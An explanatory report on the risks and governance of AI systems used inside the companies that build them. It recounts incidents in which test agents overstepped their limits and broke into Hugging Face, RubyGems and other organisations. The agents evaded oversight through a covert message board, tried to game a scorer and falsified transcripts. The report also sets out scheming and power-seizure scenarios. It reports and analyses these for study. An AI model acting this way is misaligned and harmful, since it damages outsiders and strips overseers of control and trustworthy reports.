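# Governing risks from AI systems used only inside the company that built them

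## What does it mean to deploy an AI system only inside the company that built it?

Internal deployment means using an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. Before their newest systems go on sale, large AI developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), use them to write software, run experiments and analyse data. Some systems never go on sale. Most of these systems run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many are agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions, such as searching files or running programs, with little step-by-step human direction. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies that must report such use to regulators, developers usually use a frontier model internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

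Legal rules about dangerous products mostly begin to apply when someone supplies the product to someone else. This makes them hard to apply to a company that builds a powerful AI system, uses it internally and sells nothing.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access and use exclusively within the developing organisation. The system must already be functioning and performing tasks, which separates it from a tool still under construction. An earlier definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is almost the same, except that the system is available exclusively *for* the organisation. This difference matters because an agent that gathers data from the open internet for its developer works for the company, but much of what it does happens elsewhere. "Internal" therefore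 describes who uses a system, not where it has effects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) has a narrower definition, limited to models that carry out "privileged tasks" within the laboratory, which would presumably exclude a chatbot that answers staff questions about holiday pay.

Internal deployment is distinct from development, testing and external deployment. Development means building and adjusting a system, for example by training a model on a company's code so that it can navigate the company's software. Testing measures what a system can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge, to see whether it could produce proofs that experts would accept. Internal deployment begins when the company puts the system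 to work. Meta did this with TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, which it used on Instagram and Facebook and, according to Stix and colleagues, nowhere else. External deployment makes a system available to customers, partners or the public. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Both releases were external deployments, even though few partners received Mythos 5.

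### When a test does useful work

These categories suit a product that a company builds, then checks, then uses, but frontier models often do not follow that order. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The result came out of an evaluation, so the same exercise tested the model and produced new mathematics. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems to find out whether advanced models could contribute to research.

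By October this kind of exercise had grown much larger. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad set of new results from what the company called an "internal frontier model", which it was still preparing for release. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) put the number of papers at 722. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is sold to the public. OpenAI described the work as evaluation and also hoped it would advance human knowledge. These aims are compatible, but a regulator who exempts testing and covers use would have no obvious way to classify the work.

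Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography have a similar history but matter more to people outside the company. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company published four papers it had produced with unreleased Claude models, as part of an effort to test what its systems can do. One paper describes a quantum attack on certain problems about module lattices, the mathematical structures beneath ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that the US government chose to withstand future quantum computers. The attack does not break the standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers. If *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays fixed, the attack's running time grows as *n* to a power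 proportional to log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. At the sizes used in practice, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, making it less efficient than known attacks. The panel expects improvements to the method but could not yet tell whether they will matter in practice.

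The panel's members knew of the work because Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The public first heard of it through rumours, and Otto recounts a weekend of speculation after a newspaper reported that AI companies were holding back important findings about encryption.

Developers sometimes mark the point at which internal use starts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which sets out how the company tested the model, has a separate section on the alignment assessment it ran before internal deployment. In this 24-hour review, the company assessed whether the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions before staff began using it more widely as an agent. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, during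 monitored internal use.

Kwon and Casper think that a sharper definition won't solve this problem, since a model can go from experiment to something the company depends on with no clear moment of deployment. They suggest that rules might instead use a functional test: whether the system does consequential work that the organisation relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. A cruder alternative is to limit the total computation a company may use to run a model before duties apply. Regulators could verify this more easily, but the amount of computation may not reflect the danger. A test based on what the company relies on, however, could miss work that mainly affects other people. For example, OpenAI does not rely on the 722 mathematics manuscripts to run its business.

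### Configuration, access and application

Kwon and Casper find three differences between internal and external use. One is configuration, which covers what a system is allowed to do and what safeguards constrain it. Before selling a model, a company typically trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its output and restricts how customers may use it. Its own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. There are good reasons for this. For example, a team measuring how much a model knows about pathogens learns little if the model refuses to answer. The company may also grant permissions that no customer receives, such as reading its private code, starting training runs or calling on other internal systems. Stix and colleagues consider a more extreme arrangement, in which a system can alter its own weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine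 how a model behaves), its successor's weights, or the mechanisms that oversee it. They acknowledged in 2025 that no public evidence showed which permissions internal systems really had, so their account describes what a company could do.

Access concerns who can use the system and how deeply they can change it. Customers use a defined interface that meters and logs their requests. An employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, or connect the model to new tools, and could cause harm deliberately or through a badly written instruction. Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for the whole company, for chosen teams and for a handful of leaders. Restricting access leaves fewer people to notice misuse. The user can also be another AI system. One system can decide which others to invoke, and several can work together with little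 human supervision, producing behaviour that none of them would show alone.

Kwon and Casper use "application" to mean the work an AI system does. An internal system may design experiments, plan strategy from confidential information or study detailed records of how users behave. Much of the concern is about AI research automation, the use of AI systems to build and test other AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's code, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher".

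Of the three differences, application seems the most durable. Configuration can differ less than the comparison implies, because Anthropic's outside partners received Mythos 5 with safeguards lifted, and companies can add safeguards to internal models. Customers, too, can let agents run code on their own machines, but they cannot have a closed model work on training its successor with the developer's private code and computing clusters.

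### Why companies keep strong models inside

Caution explains some of the delay in releasing models. A company that suspects a model has dangerous capabilities has good reason to examine it before outsiders can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and held back Voice Engine, a speech model it finished in late 2022, until early 2024, using the time for safety research.

Stix and colleagues stress a commercial motive for internal deployment. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, and a model that could do their job might be worth more used internally than sold. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Secrecy would add to the advantage, because rivals could not use or study the model. Kwon and Casper add that some uses are too valuable, or too risky, to expose to outsiders.

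Stix and colleagues predicted from this that companies might release less and less. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, credited its results to an internal version of Astra, and in September Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had been released. Companies still release models to earn revenue. But Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared goal is a safe superintelligence, has announced no plans to sell anything before it gets there. If it keeps to that, every system it builds before the last will be internal.

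### Harm, injury and the other legal terms

The law distinguishes between several ideas that ordinary speech treats as one. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as a broken leg, a stolen file or a lost job. A legal injury is the invasion of an interest that a court will protect. Either can occur without the other. Someone who walks across a neighbour's field without permission commits a trespass even if they damage nothing. A shopkeeper whom a better shop puts out of business is harmed but usually suffers no legal injury.

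Risk is the possibility of future harm, and covers both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose a firm stores explosives in a town. The neighbours are at risk from the first day, even though nothing has exploded. If the explosives go off, the firm may face liability, which is a legal duty to answer for the damage, usually by paying for it. Regulation can apply earlier. A public authority can require a licence, inspect the building and fine the owner for a faulty lock before anything explodes or anyone sues.

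To have standing, the right to bring a case, a plaintiff in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that has occurred or is imminent, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that the court can remedy it. A general worry about what a company might be doing privately is not enough. This requirement is a serious obstacle to lawsuits over internal AI use, because the people exposed to a system may not know that it exists.

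### Three cases

Whether a company must answer for purely internal use depends on what the system does to other people, and here the possibilities divide.

In one case, a system that the company never offered to anyone acts on outsiders by breaking into a computer, sending a message or damaging a service. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is an example. The victim has a familiar kind of injury, and the dispute will be about who is liable and on what grounds.

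An internal system can also process information about outsiders without disclosing any of it. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, as writing that the AI model Grok would "read every post and watch every video" on X, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. A company might also have an internal model search private messages or infer people's moods from their behaviour. If no employee ever looks at the results, it is debatable whether anyone has suffered a legal injury, and older ideas about privacy and property lead to conflicting answers.

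In the remaining case, which is the hardest to fit to a lawsuit, the system touches no outsider and perhaps handles no personal information, but it changes what the company can do or build next. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and, the companies wrote, pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models, and moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027.

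Two companies learned something about security measures that everyone uses, so how they guarded that knowledge mattered to everyone, even if nobody's messages were read. Suing them would be difficult because no one could yet point to an injury. Kwon and Casper make a related argument about AI research automation. They argue that internal deployment comes before external deployment and influences it, so choices that no outsider can examine determine which systems the public will meet later, and how soon. If the law is to cover this case, it will probably have to do so by regulating risk.

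The same system can belong to more than one case. A coding agent that improves a training program belongs to the third case until it accesses someone else's computer over a network. A model that studies customers' conversations to train its successor belongs to both the second and third.

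## What harm have internally used models already done to outsiders?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that models being tested had entered other organisations' computer systems. The most serious case was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, carried out mainly by an OpenAI research model that nobody outside the company could use. In nearly every case, the models had got out of test environments that should have isolated them from the internet.

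These models were technically in training or testing rather than internal deployment, and in several cases an outside firm ran the test. But the developers ran them much as they run models internally, with reduced safeguards and no customer or regulator watching. The distinction also matters little to a company that lost data in an intrusion.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The first signs came in May. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI intended these agents to work separately, but over the following weeks other agents found such notes and added their own, turning an internal software service into an unofficial message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. The same day, other agents used already-public credentials to create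 a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet use.

On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The responders on call saw that agents were using the message board but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July heavy agent activity took down the service that hosted the board, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response still did not know that the agents had been communicating, though colleagues had seen it in both May and June.

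Agents had internet access again on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and began running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters, or groups of connected machines. They were still copying source code on 13 July, the last day of the intrusion.

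Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack carried out from start to finish by an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security tool flagged strange activity in OpenAI's research systems, which agents had by then also penetrated. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role on 21 July.

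OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until nine days after they first took secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and a week after they had stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar delay could be much more serious if the target were a bank or a hospital. The nine-day count also makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because it leaves out the weeks in which staff had seen parts of the problem. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

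### The research model and what it reached

OpenAI's description of the main model changed within a week. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July it said the latter was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A rule that applies only to products on their way to market would not cover such a prototype.

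The technical report describes the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. Agents running on the prototype carried out the main break-in. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI stopped all use of the prototype on 25 July.

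The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's cloud services, messaging system and private network. Some of what they took belonged to users, including a 731-megabyte private file of test material from one user's account. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and advise users to change their access tokens.

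Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction of the hack, told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive command to its cloud services only as a simulation. That may explain why Hugging Face lost secrets and working time but kept its systems.

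The agents also harmed other organisations. They used an unsecured application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack, but did not compromise Modal's own platform. According to OpenAI's July update, the agents entered four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay and stage material and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI was also a victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 secrets on the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

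OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the full extent of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate deserves less weight because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned about these agents.

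Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack on the company. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so the staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to records of the incident. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned in six days at the company's offices.

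OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them communicated through the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The investigators also corrected the first explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had said that its models were looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But their messages and written reasoning show that they assumed an automated scorer would reject such answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI later disclosed that its version of the scorer did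 not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Many of the agents described the attack in their reasoning as unethical or outside their assignment, then took part anyway. A few refused. This suggests that recognising a boundary may not stop a model from crossing it, at least when hundreds of other agents are urging it on. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and transcripts are the main evidence of what happened.

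The inquiry was independent in some respects. METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked an omission.

The inquiry's scope was narrow, though. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI set, according to Greenblatt (2026). That period began after the missed warnings of May and June and ended before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and planned to prevent a repetition. They also did not see the company's technical report before it was published. The inquiry is therefore much better evidence about the agents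 than about the company, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of who there knew what, and when.

### RubyGems

Two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, someone attacked RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby code packages. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported in May that hundreds of malicious packages had appeared over two days and that the registry had stopped accepting new users. Nobody had then publicly connected the attack to an AI company.

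On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to internal OpenAI agents that were looking up information on the web. They found that the agents had tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys, the codes that let software act on a user's behalf, but could not tell whether any attempt had succeeded. They worked only from the public packages, without access to the agents' reasoning.

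Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sets out the evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code looked machine-written. He finds it most persuasive that the packages targeted the same kind of material, by similar means, as agents that had misused some abandoned wikis. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, puts the number of packages at about 2,000 and reports OpenAI's reply that the agents' tasks were benign. The tasks may well have been benign, but that does not answer the complaint about what the agents actually did.

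RubyGems had reportedly heard nothing from OpenAI before September. According to Willison, either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after two similar incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the European Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that EU law required.

### Anthropic, Google and the tests at Irregular

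After OpenAI's admission in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

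Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used the firm's credentials to go further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

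Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were pursuing the task it had given them. That distinction is fair for a company deciding what to fix, but it matters less to the owner of the database.

Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September, after a *Wall Street Journal* report, that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had run this test too, and that the test's fictional target shared a name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials it had found in the others. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real, and it reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone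 awry*). Google told the affected companies and said that the incidents had caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) lists Meta's models among those that reached outside systems during Irregular's tests. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in a test at Irregular. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions on outside services while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after that test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

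### Comparing the incidents

| Incident | Model | Safeguards | Damage to outsiders | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Mainly an internal-only prototype; also GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking filters off; no monitoring of reasoning | Code run on 41 servers; loss of credentials, private data and four code repositories | Hugging Face |
| RubyGems, May | Internal OpenAI agents, according to Kitts and colleagues | Unclear | Registry closed to new users; attempted theft of keys | RubyGems; outside researchers later traced it to OpenAI |
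| Three organisations, from April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Filters and usual monitoring off; safety training intact | Loss of credentials and access to company data; malicious code on 15 systems | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Three companies, May | Gemini, in testing before release | Unclear | Unauthorised entry; no damage, according to Google | Irregular says the laboratories heard in late July |

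Models that companies also release to customers can cause this kind of harm. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack in the same month that OpenAI released it, and Anthropic's internal research model was more restrained than Opus 4.7. In the cases where developers have described their safeguards, they had removed protections that customers' versions have. This suggests that how a company configures a model matters at least as much as whether it sells it. The Hugging Face case still gives some reason to worry about internal prototypes in particular, because OpenAI had trained the prototype involved for the persistence and teamwork that made the attack possible.

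Both the damage and the evidence for it varied widely. Hugging Face's losses are the best documented because it published its own account. Most of what is known about the organisations that Claude and Gemini entered comes from the models' developers. Google may be right that its model caused no damage, but guessing a password and entering a private system is an intrusion even if nothing is taken.

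Detection was poor almost everywhere. None of the four developers is known to have stopped one of its models during an intrusion. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Anthropic searched for incidents only after one at another company, and found its own up to three months after they happened. There have therefore probably been more cases than are known.

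Still, these incidents show that a company can harm people with a model it has never offered them. The victims suffered break-ins, stolen credentials, copied data and cleanup costs. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. But in every case the model acted on somebody else's computer or account, so the incidents don't show whether a company can harm outsiders with a model that never leaves its own systems.

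## How could internal use cause harm if nothing leaves the company?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that testing a model shortly before release is inadequate, because a company can endanger the public earlier, merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Testing before sale suits cars and drugs because a bad one mostly hurts the people who use it, and it would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But someone may also steal the model before release, or employees may misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging further research or copying its own weights to outside hardware, even while still in training.

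METR accepts that these tests prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and are probably necessary. But it objects to treating a model as safe until it is released. It also argues that a company developing models in secret exposes the public to risk without their knowledge or consent.

Three months later, Stix and colleagues described two scenarios in more detail. In "loss of control via automated AI R&D", a company uses AI to do AI research, progress becomes too fast for people to supervise, and a system with its own goals may gather power inside the company. In "undetected and unconstrained power accumulation", the AI does what it is told, and the danger comes from the people who control it. Both scenarios depend on automated AI research, which was mostly a forecast in April 2025.

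### How much AI research do AI systems now do?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI does. The scale runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

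According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore using its own AI to judge how important that AI had become, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure of 26%.

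OpenAI measures effort instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By November the figure was 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. A day of agent time may achieve much less than a day of a researcher's time. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to release a system.

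Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows a similar division between carrying out research and directing it. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude models achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

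None of this establishes how much faster the models themselves are improving. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and, with good reason, distrusted this kind of evidence. It cited the small sample, the framing of the questions and past research showing that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up.

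METR's own assessment is the best evidence so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They found that an index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

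The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so real research may have accelerated less. According to a summary by Globaia, the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

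### Faults that pass to the next model

Suppose a model has a fault that its developer has not noticed. The fault may be a simple flaw, such as a tendency to discard useful training examples, or misalignment, meaning that the model's goals differ from those its developer intended. The company uses the model to help build its successor by filtering training data, writing code and grading the successor's answers, and the fault affects what the successor learns. The same model also helps to test the successor, so the tests miss the problem. The successor, which is more capable, then helps to build the next model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

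The early steps have already happened. AI agents at the leading companies write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply some of the feedback used in training. Some agents have misbehaved in the process. For example, OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled. Companies also cannot count on tests to identify a misaligned model. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary Claude models from "Hacker-Opus", a version that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned.

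People directly check very little of this activity. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and staff review about 50 of them. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human reviewers see at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. The calculation covers dedicated safety review but not engineers checking their own agents' work. That check has limits too. In one trial, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

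The later steps remain conjecture. Pistillo and colleagues give examples of misbehaving agents, but no examples of a model in ordinary use passing its misalignment to a successor, or of that misalignment growing over several generations.

Stix and colleagues go further and imagine a system that schemes, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. A company tells it to improve AI research. It cuts training costs to a third, and the grateful developers give it more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, so it works around them, and each success reinforces the habit. Eventually it hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring and gains covert control of the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did get around controls and take over internal services, which makes the middle of this story easier to believe. But they were trying to deceive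 a test's scorer, and there is no evidence from that episode that they were pursuing a lasting plan for power.

### Capability that outruns safety work

Even a perfectly obedient model could cause trouble by making research too fast. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given performance. If efficiency starts at *E*<sub>0</sub> and multiplies by *k* each year, then after *t* years it is

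*E*(*t*) = *E*<sub>0</sub> × *k*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The paper takes the normal annual growth factor, *k*, as 3 and supposes that automating AI research raises it to 9. Solving 9<sup>*t*</sup> = 3 gives *t* = ½, so the company now needs six months to make a normal year's progress. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but the speed has only doubled. Tripling it would require *k* to be 27, and a normal year's progress would then take four months.

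This hypothetical company has therefore sped up about as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, although METR measured benchmark scores, not efficiency. So the first step of this pathway has probably occurred. In the next step, the company replaces each system before anyone has examined it properly, and safety research falls behind. OpenAI says it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace. But automation also speeds up safety research, as the experiment on weak supervisors shows. Whether the danger grows depends on whether capabilities research or safety research speeds up more, and neither METR's estimate nor the companies' figures settle that.

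Developers can also slow down. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed extra security restrictions on Astra. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

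Public preparation depends on outsiders knowing how fast AI development is moving. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as plausible that the company had already passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The discrepancy between the public and private accounts is modest, but a government deciding when to act would want to know about it.

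### Power from a capability nobody else knows about

In their other scenario, Stix and colleagues suppose that automating AI research sets off an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capability that comes mostly from better software. Because the company doesn't need a vast new data centre, outsiders see nothing unusual. The company then has an enormous workforce of AI systems that can outcompete human firms in almost any business, while regulators and trade unions struggle to respond. Governments may come to depend on these systems and unintentionally give the company political power.

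A small group might also seize power deliberately. In one hypothetical example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and use it to produce propaganda, find people's psychological weaknesses or break into automated military systems. They might need very few people to help them, whereas a traditional coup needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to take part or reveal the plan.

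Companies have gained capabilities that outsiders did not know about, including the methods used to find the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December. In its first weeks of restricted use, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. A company with bad intentions could have kept such a list secret, but Anthropic helped selected organisations fix their software. The use of such capabilities to seize power is still conjecture.

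The claim that an explosion would be invisible is also open to doubt. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress, and Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that even the world's most brilliant people, given a hundredth of a leading company's computing power, would achieve less than that company does now. If computing power limits progress this much, a company would find it hard to race ahead without large purchases of chips and electricity that others could notice. Outsiders would be less likely to notice if the company already owned the machines and put them to a different use.

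### Steering decisions with other people's data

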